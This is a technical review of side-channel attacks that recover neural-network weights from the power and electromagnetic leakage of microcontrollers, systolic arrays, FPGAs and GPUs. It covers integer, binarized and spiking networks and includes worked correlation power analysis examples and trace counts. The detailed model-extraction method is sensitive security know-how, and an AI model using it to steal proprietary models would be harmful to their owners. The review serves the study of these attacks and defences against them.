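| Top-1 accuracy (original 62.36%) | 61.36% | 0.10% | 59.29% |
| Top-5 accuracy (original 84.91%) | 84.27% | 0.50% | 84.74% |

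In the second scenario, the recovered network did no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories. Jap and colleagues attribute this to the poor match between the attacker's leakage model and the simulated chip, and consider this case rare in practice. Errors in the biases seem to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. The average weight error was the lowest of the three scenarios, but the biases were off by about 26,000 on average. In the third scenario, more than half the weights were wrong but every bias was right, and the recovered network worked nearly as well as the original.

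The low share of correct weights in the third scenario is surprising. When each bit has its own known coefficient, shifting the bits one place changes the predicted leakage, so the attack should no longer confuse 3 and 6. Noise is unlikely to explain the low share, because even if the Hamming weight of the product had a variance of only 2, the correct weight would have a correlation of about 0.9 under the plain Hamming-weight model. Batina and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.1 for the wide product on a real chip, so the simulation is better evidence of how well a network tolerates wrong weights than of how many traces an attack would take.

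### Recent measurements on microcontrollers

*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a real 8-bit network running on a Cortex-M4. The paper is mainly about a defence, but the researchers first measured the network without it. They built the network in TensorFlow, quantized it with TensorFlow's format for small devices, and ran it on a ChipWhisperer-Lite board at 7.37 MHz. The first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each.

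The program used an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total in a register. It never stored the separate products, so the attack had to predict the running total. Joud and colleagues had left the case of totals kept in a register to future work, and here the power measurements revealed these totals.

Casalino and colleagues targeted the second to eighth weights of each neuron, 35 in all. Using the HW model, they recovered 34 of them with fewer than 50,000 traces. They repeated the attack on five sets of 50,000 traces with different random inputs, and the true value of the remaining weight did not rank first in every set. They suspect the choice of inputs caused this.

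They left out the first weight of each neuron because it was ambiguous. For every other weight, they assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier ones correctly. The 97% success rate therefore applies to single weights under favourable conditions. A complete attack would also have to resolve the first weight and handle any resulting mistakes.

In the experiment, some weights leaked during their own multiplication, some during the next one, and some during both. In one neuron, the eighth weight was visible only while the processor was handling the ninth. An attacker who cuts the trace into one piece per multiplication and searches only the matching piece would miss it. Casalino and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the processor carries out the combined multiply-and-add instruction.

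Ding and colleagues had measured the electromagnetic leakage of an 8-bit network on another Cortex-M4, running at 168 MHz. They averaged 20 measurements of 100,000 traces each, starting from the second weight to avoid the doubling problem. They were testing a defence, so they used the known weights to find the moment of strongest leakage for each multiplication. They did not report how many weights an attacker could recover.

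Both experiments focused on the first layer, where the attacker knows the inputs exactly. Qaiss and colleagues think whole integer networks may be easier to recover than floating-point ones, but left the question to future work because the large models they had in mind mostly use 16-bit floating point.

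## Integer weights in parallel multiplier arrays

A microcontroller computes one product at a time, so each weight's product appears at a separate point in the power trace. Hardware built for neural networks computes many products in every clock cycle, and the trace shows only their combined current. Researchers have still recovered 8-bit weights from arrays of nine multipliers, but correlation power analysis (CPA) has failed with as few as eight when every multiplier works on the same input.

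Most of these experiments used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. This let the researchers build and measure small accelerators of their own design.

### How a systolic array works

A systolic array is a grid of identical units, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. On every clock cycle, a unit multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a partial sum and passes data to its neighbours. Nešković and colleagues explain that this avoids a slow and resource-intensive memory access after every operation.

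In the design used by Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), each unit loads one weight and keeps it, while the inputs and partial sums move through the grid. The table shows one column of three units, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, processing three sets of inputs, a, b and c. Each cell shows the partial sum that one unit stores in one cycle.

| Cycle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁w₁ | | |
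| 2 | b₁w₁ | a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ | |
| 3 | c₁w₁ | b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ | a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ |
| 4 | | c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ | b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + b₃w₃ |
| 5 | | | c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ |

Unit 3 produces a finished sum in each of the last three cycles. A full grid has several such columns, one for each neuron, and every input moves to the next column each cycle.

In another design, the wavefront array, the partial sum stays in its unit while the inputs and weights move. The same unit therefore stores a₁w₁, then a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, and so on until its sum is complete.

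### Why the Hamming distance fits

A unit overwrites its partial-sum register on every cycle, so the current it draws depends on the Hamming distance between the old and new values. For example, if a unit with a weight of 11 receives inputs of 5 and then 3, its register changes from 55 (110111) to 33 (100001) and three bits flip.

Li and colleagues compared leakage models on a TPU-style array of nine units. They recovered one of the three columns with the HD model, but nothing from 460,000 traces when they used only the Hamming weight (HW) of the new value.

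The other units' registers flip at the same time and add to the measured current. If n units draw similar but unrelated currents, the correlation for the correct guess cannot exceed 1/√n, which is 0.33 for nine units. The attacker therefore needs more traces, but the unrelated activity averages out as traces accumulate. Units that share an input are a bigger problem because their currents can also correlate with the attacker's predictions.

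### Chained CPA

Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues attacked both designs in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (2021). They built each as a 3×3 array on a Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA, with 8-bit inputs and weights and 18-bit partial sums. The paper extends Yoshida, Kubota and colleagues' *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack using Correlation Power Analysis* (2020), which covered only the wavefront array.

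The first weight in each sum is the hardest to identify, because the array adds its product to zero, which makes the weight easy to confuse with its double or half. Choosing the wrong one spoils every later prediction, so Yoshida and colleagues keep several candidates and let the later weights decide between them:

1. Score all 256 values for the first weight and keep the best J.
2. For each of these, calculate the first partial sum, score all 256 values for the second weight, and keep the best one.
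3. Do the same for the third weight, using both earlier weights to calculate the partial sum.
4. Choose the chain whose last weight has the highest correlation.

With J = 4, this takes 256 + 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,304 tests, whereas testing every combination of three weights would take 16.8 million.

One column of the test array held the weights 22, 46 and 73. In one attempt, plain CPA chose 11 for the first weight and then returned 23 and 36 for the others. The first two results are exactly half the true weights, but half of 73 is 36.5, so the final partial sum fits the measurements less well. Chained CPA can detect the mistake from this poorer fit.

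The researchers attacked each of the three columns with three sets of inputs, making nine attempts per array:

| Array | Traces | Successes, plain CPA | Successes, chained CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavefront | 20,000 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| TPU-style | 50,000 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

(Both TPU-style counts include an attempt that returned −72 for a weight of −73.)

Chained CPA failed twice, both times on the column −92, −20 and −104, for which it returned the true weights divided by four: −23, −5 and −26. All three true weights are multiples of four, so the divided values are also integers, and the error can't be detected from later weights in the column. Chained CPA was run three times on this column, so a majority vote would also have given the wrong weights.

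An attacker could try to settle such cases by loading the recovered weights onto another device and comparing its outputs with the target's. Yoshida and colleagues point out that nobody had yet shown how to confirm every weight this way.

### The figure of 100,000 traces

Méndez Real and Salvador write that Yoshida and colleagues needed 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights, citing the 2020 and 2021 papers together. The 2021 paper, which reports 20,000 traces for the wavefront array and 50,000 for the TPU-style one, does not support this figure. If the number comes from the 2020 paper, it applies to a 3×3 wavefront array, the only design attacked there. Li and colleagues also collected 100,000 traces in one experiment, but from a single column with three weights, and found that 20,000 were enough.

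Even the 2021 figures are the numbers of traces recorded, not the minimum needed. On the wavefront array, the correct value of one column's first weight ranked highest after about 200 traces, although its lead stayed small. The correct value of the second weight in that column was clearly ahead after fewer than 100.

### When neighbouring columns interfere

Li and colleagues built two TPU-style arrays on another FPGA board, one with three units in a single column and one with nine in a 3×3 grid. They ran both at 1.5 MHz, slow enough for their oscilloscope to record each clock cycle in detail.

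For the single column, they used a search much like chained CPA. They kept 50 candidates for the first weight because the true value, 120, ranked only about 50th by itself. The search recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces, at a correlation of 0.063. Yoshida and colleagues must have had a far stronger signal if 100 traces could reveal a weight.

The same attack on the 3×3 array recovered only the last column. The table shows how many traces each array column required under three conditions. For the condition in the table's fourth column, the researchers set the weights in the other two array columns to zero.

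| Array column | Weights | All columns active | Other columns set to zero | After subtracting known columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23, −107, 74 | Failed with 460,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 120, 73, −96 | Failed with 460,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | −6, −31, 17 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The attack missed the same two columns in simulated traces with no noise, so measurement noise does not explain the failures. Li and colleagues traced them to inputs that affect two columns at once. While one unit multiplies an input, a unit in the neighbouring column updates a partial sum that already contains that input. For example, the bit flips in the top-right and centre units had a correlation of 0.29. Collecting more traces does not remove this interference.

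The attack recovers the weights one column at a time, starting with the last, which is the easiest because the inputs stop there. The attacker loads the recovered weights onto a second device of the same type, sets the other weights to zero, and records traces as it processes the same inputs. Subtracting these traces from the originals removes the last column's contribution and exposes the middle column. The attacker then repeats the process with both known columns to recover the first.

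This attack recovered all nine weights, and the paper reports that it needed 40,000 traces. But every trace from the target requires two matching traces from the second device, so the attacker has to record another 80,000.

Yoshida and colleagues had less trouble with their own TPU-style array. Even plain CPA recovered all three columns using the first set of inputs. Neither paper explains the difference. Yoshida and colleagues probably had a stronger signal, but that cannot be the only reason, because Li and colleagues' attack failed even without noise. Timing may also have helped, because the first inputs arrive while the array is still filling and fewer units are active.

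### How correlation falls as units are added

An accelerator with nine units is very small compared with Google's first TPU, which had 65,536. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of increasing the number of units in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*.

Their design is simpler than a systolic array. Every unit receives the same input in the same cycle, multiplies it by its own weight, and adds the product to a 32-bit register, so each unit computes one neuron. In simulation, the total power was the sum of the bit flips in all the registers, with no noise. The researchers averaged 10,000 simulations with random weights and fitted a curve to the correlation between the right guess for one unit and the total power of n units:

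ρ(n) = a · e^(−b·n) + c

The constants depend on how many products the unit has already added. When it adds the second product, a = 0.392, b = 0.450 and c = 0.465. For eight units, this gives:

ρ(8) = 0.392 × e^(−3.6) + 0.465 = 0.392 × 0.0273 + 0.465 ≈ 0.476

The table compares the fitted curve with 1/√n, the result for units with unrelated data.

| Units | Same input (fitted curve) | Unrelated data (1/√n) |
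|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.476 | 0.354 |
| 15 | 0.465 | 0.258 |
| 30 | 0.465 | 0.183 |

(The curve does not fit a single unit. It gives 0.715, while the simulated correlation is 1 by construction.)

With a shared input, the correlation levels off at 0.465 instead of falling towards zero. Brosch and colleagues attribute this to the registers' limited width. The shared input seems a better explanation, because with unrelated data the correlation would keep falling whatever the width.

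For a correlation of 0.476, the basic formula from the first section gives about 106 traces as enough to distinguish the right guess from an unrelated one. Here, though, the wrong guesses also correlate with the total, because they predict the effect of the same input. As units are added, the best wrong guess overtakes the right one. In the simulations, this happened at about ten units for the first product and about 15 for later ones. Collecting more traces would not have helped, because the simulated traces contained no noise.

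### Measurements on an FPGA

Brosch and colleagues then built the design on an Artix-7 FPGA running at 1 MHz and recorded 100,000 traces for each number of units. Even with one unit, they could not recover the first weight alone, because the current from loading the next input masked the register's bit flips. They had to guess the first two weights together, which meant testing 65,536 combinations. This worked with about 20,000 traces, but the margin was narrow, with correlations of about 0.79 for the right pair and 0.77 for the best wrong pair.

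With eight units, none of the correct weights ranked first. (One passage in the paper says this happened with more than eight.) The attack also failed at eight units when the researchers targeted the eighth weight and assumed the attacker already knew the first seven. Weights from a trained digit classifier gave similar results.

These limits apply to attacks that predict one unit at a time from the power consumption of the whole chip. Li and colleagues' subtraction method would not obviously avoid them, because the attacker must first be able to recover one set of weights. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need a probe small enough to pick up only a few units, four or fewer on their FPGA.

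### Measuring part of the chip

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted 8-bit weights from the Tensor Cores of the graphics processor in Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, running at 920 MHz. These matrix-multiplication circuits work in parallel on a much larger scale than the FPGA arrays. The researchers used infrared images of the exposed chip to find the relevant circuits and held a small electromagnetic probe above one group of them.

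Horvath and colleagues also changed the leakage model to add up predictions for many threads. A graphics processor runs threads in groups of 32, and threads in the same group often apply the same weights to different inputs, so one guess for a weight predicts leakage from many threads at once. Activity that earlier attacks had treated as noise became part of the signal. This summing would not help against Brosch and colleagues' design, where every unit has a different weight.

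### What the attacker must know about the hardware

To predict a Hamming distance, the attacker has to know what each register held before and after a given clock cycle. This depends on how data moves through the array, when each unit starts, and what its register initially contains. Yoshida and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all this, as well as the network's layers, activation functions and biases. They consider this assumption realistic for accelerators with an open-source or standard design. The attacker does not need to see the network's outputs. Encrypting the stored weights does not stop the attack, because the chip has to decrypt them before use.

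Li and colleagues make a similar assumption, arguing that hardware designs are usually public even when the trained network is secret. The survey by Horváth and colleagues lists knowledge of the hardware as a requirement for Yoshida and colleagues' attack but not for this one, although Li and colleagues' paper states it. Their FPGA also emitted a signal at the start of each computation, which made the right clock cycles easy to find, but a commercial accelerator might not provide such a signal.

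An attacker who does not know the design has to work it out first. Horváth and colleagues list one study, by Gongye and others, that recovered an FPGA accelerator's hardware architecture and some of its weights. According to Brosch and colleagues, the study's method recovered weights only when all inputs except one were zero, because otherwise the accelerator processed several unknown weights at once.

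## Binarized and spiking networks

A binarized network restricts every weight to +1 or −1, so an attacker has only two candidates for each. Researchers have recovered such weights from FPGA circuits with 400 to about 45,000 traces, usually by guessing three or four weights together. Like binarized networks, spiking networks avoid multiplication, because their neurons only add weights. An attack on a spiking network needed about 2,000 traces for each pair of weights, but it worked only with a probe that could isolate a single neuron.

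### Arithmetic with single bits

In the first layer, where the inputs are ordinary numbers such as pixel values, the hardware passes each input on unchanged if the weight is +1 and negates it if the weight is −1.

In later layers, the inputs are also +1 or −1. The hardware represents +1 by the bit 1 and −1 by the bit 0. The product is 1 if the input bit and the weight bit match and 0 if they differ, an operation called XNOR. To add n products, the circuit only has to count the matches:

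sum = 2 × matches − n

For example, three matches out of four give a sum of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, which equals 1 + 1 + 1 − 1. The neuron adds a bias, which is still an ordinary integer, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise.

### Guessing four weights together

If the input bit is x, the product bit is x for a weight of +1 and 1 − x for a weight of −1. The predictions for the two candidate weights therefore have correlations with the traces of the same size but opposite signs, so the attacker can choose between them only by knowing whether a 1 raises or lowers the readings. The signal is also weak. If 1,000 unrelated bits switch at the same time, each has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the total.

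Many circuits never store individual products. The first stored value is often a sum that depends on several weights, so the attacker has to guess all of them to predict it. With k binary weights there are 2ᵏ candidates, or 16 for k = 4.

Suppose the chip stores the four secret weights +1, −1, +1 and +1 as 1011, and its power use follows the Hamming weight (HW) of the number of matches. Each cell below gives the number of matches and, after the arrow, its HW.

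| Input bits | 1011 (correct) | 1010 (one wrong) | 0100 (all wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 4 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| 0011 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 1000 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| 1100 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| 0100 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 1 |

Over all 16 possible inputs, the closest rivals to the correct candidate have two wrong weights, and their predictions have a correlation of 0.32 with the correct ones. By the corrected formula from the first section, rejecting them takes about 1.5 times as many traces as rejecting an unrelated guess. With 8-bit integer weights, rivals often have correlations of 0.97 or more. Binary weights also avoid the confusion between a weight and its double, since 2 is not a possible weight.

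The attacker can work through a neuron's n weights in groups of k, which takes (n/k) × 2ᵏ tests. A neuron with 784 inputs needs 3,136 tests with groups of four, about 25,000 with groups of eight, and 3.2 million with groups of sixteen.

### An attack on an adder tree

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) attacked a binarized network that recognizes handwritten digits. They built the network on a Kintex-7 FPGA running at 24 MHz, mainly to compare it with a masked redesign. The network has 784 pixel inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and about 2.9 million weights.

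The circuit adds all the products for a neuron in a tree with ten stages. The first stage adds the signed pixels in pairs, the second adds those results in pairs, and so on. Each stage stores its results in registers. A second-stage register holds

±p₀ ± p₁ ± p₂ ± p₃

where the p values are four known pixels and the signs are four secret weights. Dubey and colleagues targeted these registers, with 16 candidates for each. A later stage would also work, but the number of candidates grows quickly: a third-stage register depends on eight weights and has 256.

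They predicted the current from the Hamming distance (HD) between a register's old and new values, using a simulator that tracked every register in each clock cycle. The network has 3,082 neurons and classifies an image in about 3,000 cycles, so the tree evidently starts a new neuron nearly every cycle. A register's old value is therefore the sum of the same four pixels weighted by the previous neuron's weights, which the attacker already knows if they recover the neurons in order.

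Two of the 16 candidates correlated clearly with the traces, the correct one and the one with all four signs reversed. If the pixels are 200, 120, 50 and 10 and the correct signs are +, −, + and +, the two sums are 140 and −140. Dubey and colleagues expected this false positive and say it does not affect the attack. An attacker could probably use the sign of the correlation to choose between them, as with positive and negative integer weights.

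The network adds each bias after the last stage of the tree. The attacker can recover it by predicting that addition, or by predicting the neuron's output, whose sign depends on the bias. In the hidden layers, the circuit combines the products in pairs before they enter the tree, so a first-stage register already depends on four weights. The paper explains how to continue the attack through all the layers, but its weight-recovery plots cover only one group of four weights.

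### 45,000 traces or 200

The paper gives three different trace counts. In the text, the correct guess crosses the 99.99% confidence threshold after 45,000 traces, but a figure caption gives about 40,000. According to the abstract, attacks on the unprotected design can succeed with only 200.

For the original accelerator, 45,000 traces is a better figure than 200. Dubey and colleagues got the figure of 200 from the masked redesign with its random number generator switched off, which they consider equivalent to having no protection. But the redesign also has different adders and registers from the original, and the difference in leakage is large. A correlation must be about 3.72/√N to cross the threshold after N traces, which is 0.018 for 45,000 traces and 0.26 for 200.

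A correlation of 0.018 is plausible for a circuit of this size. The tree has nearly 800 registers for partial sums. If their data were unrelated, the 1/√n rule from the previous section would give a correlation of at most about 0.035 for any one register.

That rule also helps explain why the attack worked, whereas Brosch and colleagues could not recover integer weights from just eight parallel units. Their units all received the same input, so wrong guesses also correlated with the total current. In the adder tree, each second-stage register receives four different pixels, so with random images the other registers mostly add noise, which averages out over enough traces.

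### Adding one product at a time

Smaller accelerators use a single running total instead of a tree. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues (2022), in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, attacked such a circuit without an external probe. They assume a cloud service where two customers share one FPGA. The attacker's half of the chip contains a chain of buffers and measures how far a clock pulse travels along it. When the neighbouring circuit draws more current, the voltage drops and the pulse travels less far.

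The researchers guessed the first three weights together, which gives eight candidates, and used the resulting total as the starting point for the next group. The correct guess crossed the 99.99% threshold after 25,000 readings from the on-chip sensor, compared with 400 oscilloscope traces. Both figures depend on a very favourable setup. The researchers placed 256 copies of the multiply-and-add unit on the chip because a single one produced too little signal, and they started the sensor and the target at the same moment, which a real attacker could not easily do.

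*Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi et al., 2026) attacks a design that performs XNOR inside the memory cells and sends the results to a counter one by one. The counter changes only when a result is 1. For the results 0, 1, 0, 1, its values are 0, 1, 1, 2, and the number of bits that flip at each step is 0, 1, 0, 2.

They attacked an unprotected version of the counting circuit on an Artix-7 FPGA. They split the 128 input bits into groups of four and tested 16 candidates for each group, as in the worked example. (They describe their prediction as the HW of the counter in one passage and as the number of 1s among the XNOR results in another.) The correct weights stood out after 4,500 traces, a tenth as many as for the adder tree. A likely reason is that the circuit is small. It used 193 of the FPGA's lookup tables, compared with about 20,000 for the accelerator in *MaskedNet*.

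On a microcontroller, the attacker may be able to recover binary weights from timing, without using correlations. *Leaky Nets* describes a program that negates the input only when the weight is −1. The negation takes extra clock cycles, so the running time reveals each weight, and the attacker can read all of them in parallel. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, this attack recovered binary weights exactly, while its floating-point results had errors of up to 1%. The attack would not work on the adder tree, which takes the same time whatever the weights are.

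### Hardware from standard tools

The circuits so far were the researchers' own designs or small test versions. In *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*, Ito, Homma and colleagues (2021; cited in other papers as Yli-Mäyry et al.) attacked hardware they had generated with existing tools, the open-source GUINNESS and SDSoC, a commercial product from the FPGA maker Xilinx. Using electromagnetic measurements, they identified the network's layers from a single trace and then recovered secret weights with a statistical attack.

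Horváth and colleagues classify this as an attack that requires knowledge of the inputs but not the architecture, whereas the attack on the adder tree requires both. The attacker finds the size of the convolution filters with a t-test, which checks whether two sets of measurements have different averages. Horváth and colleagues put an earlier electromagnetic attack, from *Machine Learning and Hardware security* (2020), in the same category.

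Commercial accelerators have been harder to attack. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay describe an attempt by Won and others to attack a binarized network running on Intel's Neural Compute Stick. The traces correlated somewhat with the weights, but Won and colleagues could not recover all the weights and had trouble telling when the network was running.

### How a spiking neuron works

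In a spiking network, neurons communicate through pulses called spikes. At any moment, an input's value is 1 if it carries a spike and 0 if it does not. In the integrate-and-fire model, each neuron keeps a running total called the membrane potential. When a spike arrives, the neuron adds that input's weight to the potential. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets the potential to zero.

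The table follows a neuron whose first two weights are 3 and 2. The last column shows the same spikes with both weights doubled.

| Spike on | Potential | Bits that flip | Potential with weights 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 → 3 | 2 | 0 → 6 |
| Input 2 | 3 → 5 | 2 | 6 → 10 |
| Input 2 | 5 → 7 | 1 | 10 → 14 |
| Input 1 | 7 → 10 | 3 | 14 → 20 |

As in integer networks, doubling both weights leaves the number of flipped bits unchanged, so an attacker who uses only these two inputs cannot tell the original pair from the doubled one. In a spiking neuron, though, choosing the doubled pair is harmless if the attacker also doubles the neuron's other weights and its threshold, because the copy then behaves exactly like the original. For example, the original neuron with a threshold of 9 first spikes on the fourth input, and so does the doubled neuron with a threshold of 18.

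### Recovering weights and thresholds

In *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks*, Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2023) attacked a layer of 100 integrate-and-fire neurons on an Artix-7 FPGA running at 1 MHz. The weights had four bits and the membrane potentials had 13. All the neurons received the same spikes and updated their potentials at the same time.

The attacker sends random sequences of spikes to two inputs and none to the others. The attacker guesses both weights together, which gives 2⁸ = 256 candidates, and predicts how many bits of the potential flip in the twentieth clock cycle. Waiting that long makes the potential vary more between traces. After 19 cycles, there are 210 possible combinations of spike counts for the two inputs, and either input can spike next, so the attacker has 420 transitions to compare. The neuron must not reach its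 threshold before then, because a reset would invalidate the predictions.

| Target | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two weights | Power of the whole chip | Failed with 2 million traces |
| Two weights | Probe above one neuron | About 2,000 traces |
| Threshold | Probe above one neuron | About 200 traces |

Probst and colleagues had expected the whole-chip attack to fail. In simulations with 100 neurons and no measurement noise, the attack narrowed the 256 candidates to about four or fewer in only 4.4% of cases. This is the same problem as in the integer arrays with a shared input. The researchers solved it by opening the chip package and using a probe small enough to pick up one neuron.

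To find the threshold, the attacker sends enough spikes to make the neuron fire at least once. The recovered weights let the attacker predict when the neuron would reset under each candidate threshold, and what its potential would be afterwards. Some thresholds can't be distinguished. If the weights are 20 and 30, for example, the potential can be 40 or 50 but nothing in between, so the copy works identically with any threshold from 40 to 49.

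The paper reports needing about 2,000 traces per neuron, but those traces reveal only two weights. A neuron with 784 inputs has 392 pairs of weights, and each pair needs its own spike sequences. Measuring 100 such neurons one at a time would therefore take about 78 million traces. Most of the attacks on other networks can reuse the same traces for many weights.

The attack then continues layer by layer, as in other networks. Probst and colleagues report that the results for later layers look the same, but they show results only for the first layer.

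### What one wrong weight does

A recovered binary weight is either right or completely wrong, whereas a floating-point weight can be nearly right, and the two kinds of error affect the network differently. If a floating-point weight is off by 0.005, the largest error in CSI NN's search, then with an input of 1 the neuron's sum is also off by 0.005, and the output changes slightly or not at all.

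In a binarized hidden layer, one wrong weight changes the sum by 2. A neuron with 1,024 inputs has sums with a standard deviation of about 32 if matches and mismatches are equally likely, so a change of 2 rarely matters. The chance that it reverses the output is about

√(2 / (π × 1,024)) ≈ 2.5%

For the other 97.5% of inputs, the error has no effect because the neuron outputs only the sign. When the error does change the output, it flips the sign, which is the largest change possible.

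Errors build up quickly as the number of wrong weights grows. If a fraction q of a neuron's weights is wrong, its output is wrong for about arccos(1 − 2q)/π of random inputs. The same formula gives the error rate in the next layer when a fraction q of its inputs is wrong. In the table, only the first layer has wrong weights.

| Wrong weights in layer 1 | Wrong outputs from layer 1 | Wrong outputs from layer 2 |
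|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% |

These estimates are probably too pessimistic for real images, since training tends to push a neuron's sums away from zero, but they are more realistic for random inputs. An attacker with 1% of the first layer's weights wrong would mispredict about 6% of the second layer's inputs. This weakens the correlations there, but the other predictions are still exactly right.

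Horváth and colleagues measured a related effect in ResNets, a family of image classifiers, by altering the weights and testing the accuracy. The altered weights had correlations of 0.90 to 1 with the originals, and networks with more layers were more sensitive to the changes. For binary weights split evenly between +1 and −1, a correlation of 0.90 means that 5% of them are wrong.

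## Simulated recovery of whole trained networks

Qaiss and colleagues tested in simulation whether correlation power analysis (CPA) can recover every layer of a trained network. Even with noise-free measurements, 150,000 traces were not enough to copy an eight-layer image classifier exactly, though about 5,000 were enough for a copy with the same accuracy. When they added as much noise as in published measurements of a graphics processor, the attack recovered only about a third of the first layer's weights exactly.

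The study leaves out practical difficulties such as aligning traces or finding when a weight leaks. Failures of the noise-free attack therefore come from the network's arithmetic or the attack method, not the measuring equipment.

### What the simulated attacker sees

The networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for running networks on graphics processors. Each number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. For each input image, the simulation runs the network and records one value per weight. This value is either the Hamming weight (HW) of the partial sum just after the weight's product is added, or the Hamming distance (HD) between the partial sums before and after that addition. A trace is the list of these values.

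The attacker knows the architecture and the images, and recovers the weights in the order the network uses them. For each weight, the attack tests all of the roughly 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5 and keeps the one with the highest correlation. If several tie, it takes the largest. It then uses the recovered weights, right or wrong, to calculate later partial sums and the inputs to the next layer.

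The main target classifies small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 84.45% accuracy. It has six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights. Each convolutional layer also has a batch normalization step, which rescales and shifts the outputs. The attack does not need to recover this step's parameters.

For comparison, a noise-free attack on AES recovers the full key with fewer than ten traces. The S-box scrambles its input so well that a wrong key byte gives the right Hamming weight in only about 20% of traces. The chance that any of the 255 wrong values fits all of the first six traces is about 1.4%.

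### How rounding makes two weights look the same

Without noise, the correct weight predicts every reading exactly if the earlier weights are right. The attack can then choose the wrong weight only if another candidate fits equally well in every trace. Neighbouring candidates often come close, because rounding can turn two different results into the same stored number, which Qaiss and colleagues call a collision.

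A format with only three mantissa bits shows how it happens. Between 1 and 2, such a format can store only multiples of 0.125. The gap doubles to 0.25 between 2 and 4, and to 0.5 between 4 and 8. Suppose the input is 1.375 and the two candidates are the neighbouring values 1.75 and 1.875:

1.375 × 1.75 = 2.40625, stored as 2.5

1.375 × 1.875 = 2.578125, stored as 2.5

For this input, no leakage model can distinguish the two weights. The neighbours 1 and 1.125 do not collide, because their products, 1.375 and 1.546875, become 1.375 and 1.5.

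The larger weights collide because their products are above 2, where the gap is twice as wide. A weight with a larger significand (the leading 1 plus the mantissa) gives a product above 2 for more inputs. If the inputs' significands are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a weight with significand m collides with its neighbour for about (1 − 1/m)² of inputs. That share rises from zero at m = 1 to 25% just below m = 2.

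Qaiss and colleagues also found more collisions for larger significands, but their average collision rate over all weights was about 25%, the maximum that this estimate allows. Real inputs are less evenly spread than the estimate assumes, and the researchers counted whichever neighbour collided more often.

Addition causes collisions too. Suppose the partial sum is 4.5 and the two candidates give products of 1 and 1.125:

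4.5 + 1 = 5.5, stored as 5.5

4.5 + 1.125 = 5.625, stored as 5.5

If the partial sum were only 0.5, the totals would be 1.5 and 1.625, and the format could store both. (The toy examples in the paper are similar but drop the extra bits instead of rounding.)

### Why collisions increase along a long sum

As the network adds products, the size of the partial sum tends to grow roughly with the square root of their number, because positive and negative products partly cancel. After 1,024 products, the sum is typically about 32 times as large as a single product, and the gap between neighbouring stored values is about 32 times as wide.

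Changing a weight by one unit in the last place (ULP) changes its product by roughly the spacing between adjacent floating-point values at the product's size. That is only about 1/32 of the spacing at the total's size, so the change affects the rounded total in about 3% of traces. If the total's exponent is more than 10 above the product's, rounding removes the whole product.

The measured collision rates follow this pattern. For the first weight in a sum, only multiplication causes collisions. For the second weight, the rate is about 50%, and addition causes half of those collisions. The rate approaches 100% at the end of the longest sums, which are in the first fully connected layer, where each neuron adds 2,048 products.

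Two partial sums that differ after rounding can still have the same HW. This affects the HD model less because its prediction also depends on the previous partial sum.

More traces help the attacker choose between two candidates as long as some inputs separate them. Suppose the candidates predict different readings for one image in 10,000. With 10,000 traces, the attacker has a 37% chance of never seeing a difference. With 150,000, the chance is less than one in a million. If no available image separates the candidates, the attacker can only guess.

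### Less varied data in deeper layers

A classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to one of a few categories, so its later layers discard most of the differences between images, whereas a cipher makes its data look random at every step. If a weight's input takes only a few values across all the images, the attacker can test the weight in only a few different ways, however many traces there are.

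How fast this variety disappears depends on the weights. Qaiss and colleagues attacked two untrained copies of the eight-layer network, using 10,000 traces with random pixels. One copy had weights spread evenly between −5 and 5, as in *BarraCUDA*. Its outputs grew until, in the fourth convolutional layer, they exceeded the largest 16-bit number. The other had PyTorch's default starting weights, and its outputs shrank towards zero. In both copies, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. The attack got much further into the trained network, so results for random weights are a poor guide to results for trained ones.

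Qaiss and colleagues compared attacks on the trained network using random pixels, images from CIFAR-10, and images from CIFAR-5M, a collection of five million similar pictures. Random pixels gave the most errors in nearly every layer, and the difference widened with depth. Images that the network usually misclassifies also gave more errors than other images, starting at the fifth convolutional layer. The researchers suggest that data in the deeper layers stays more varied when the inputs are the kind of images the network is meant to process.

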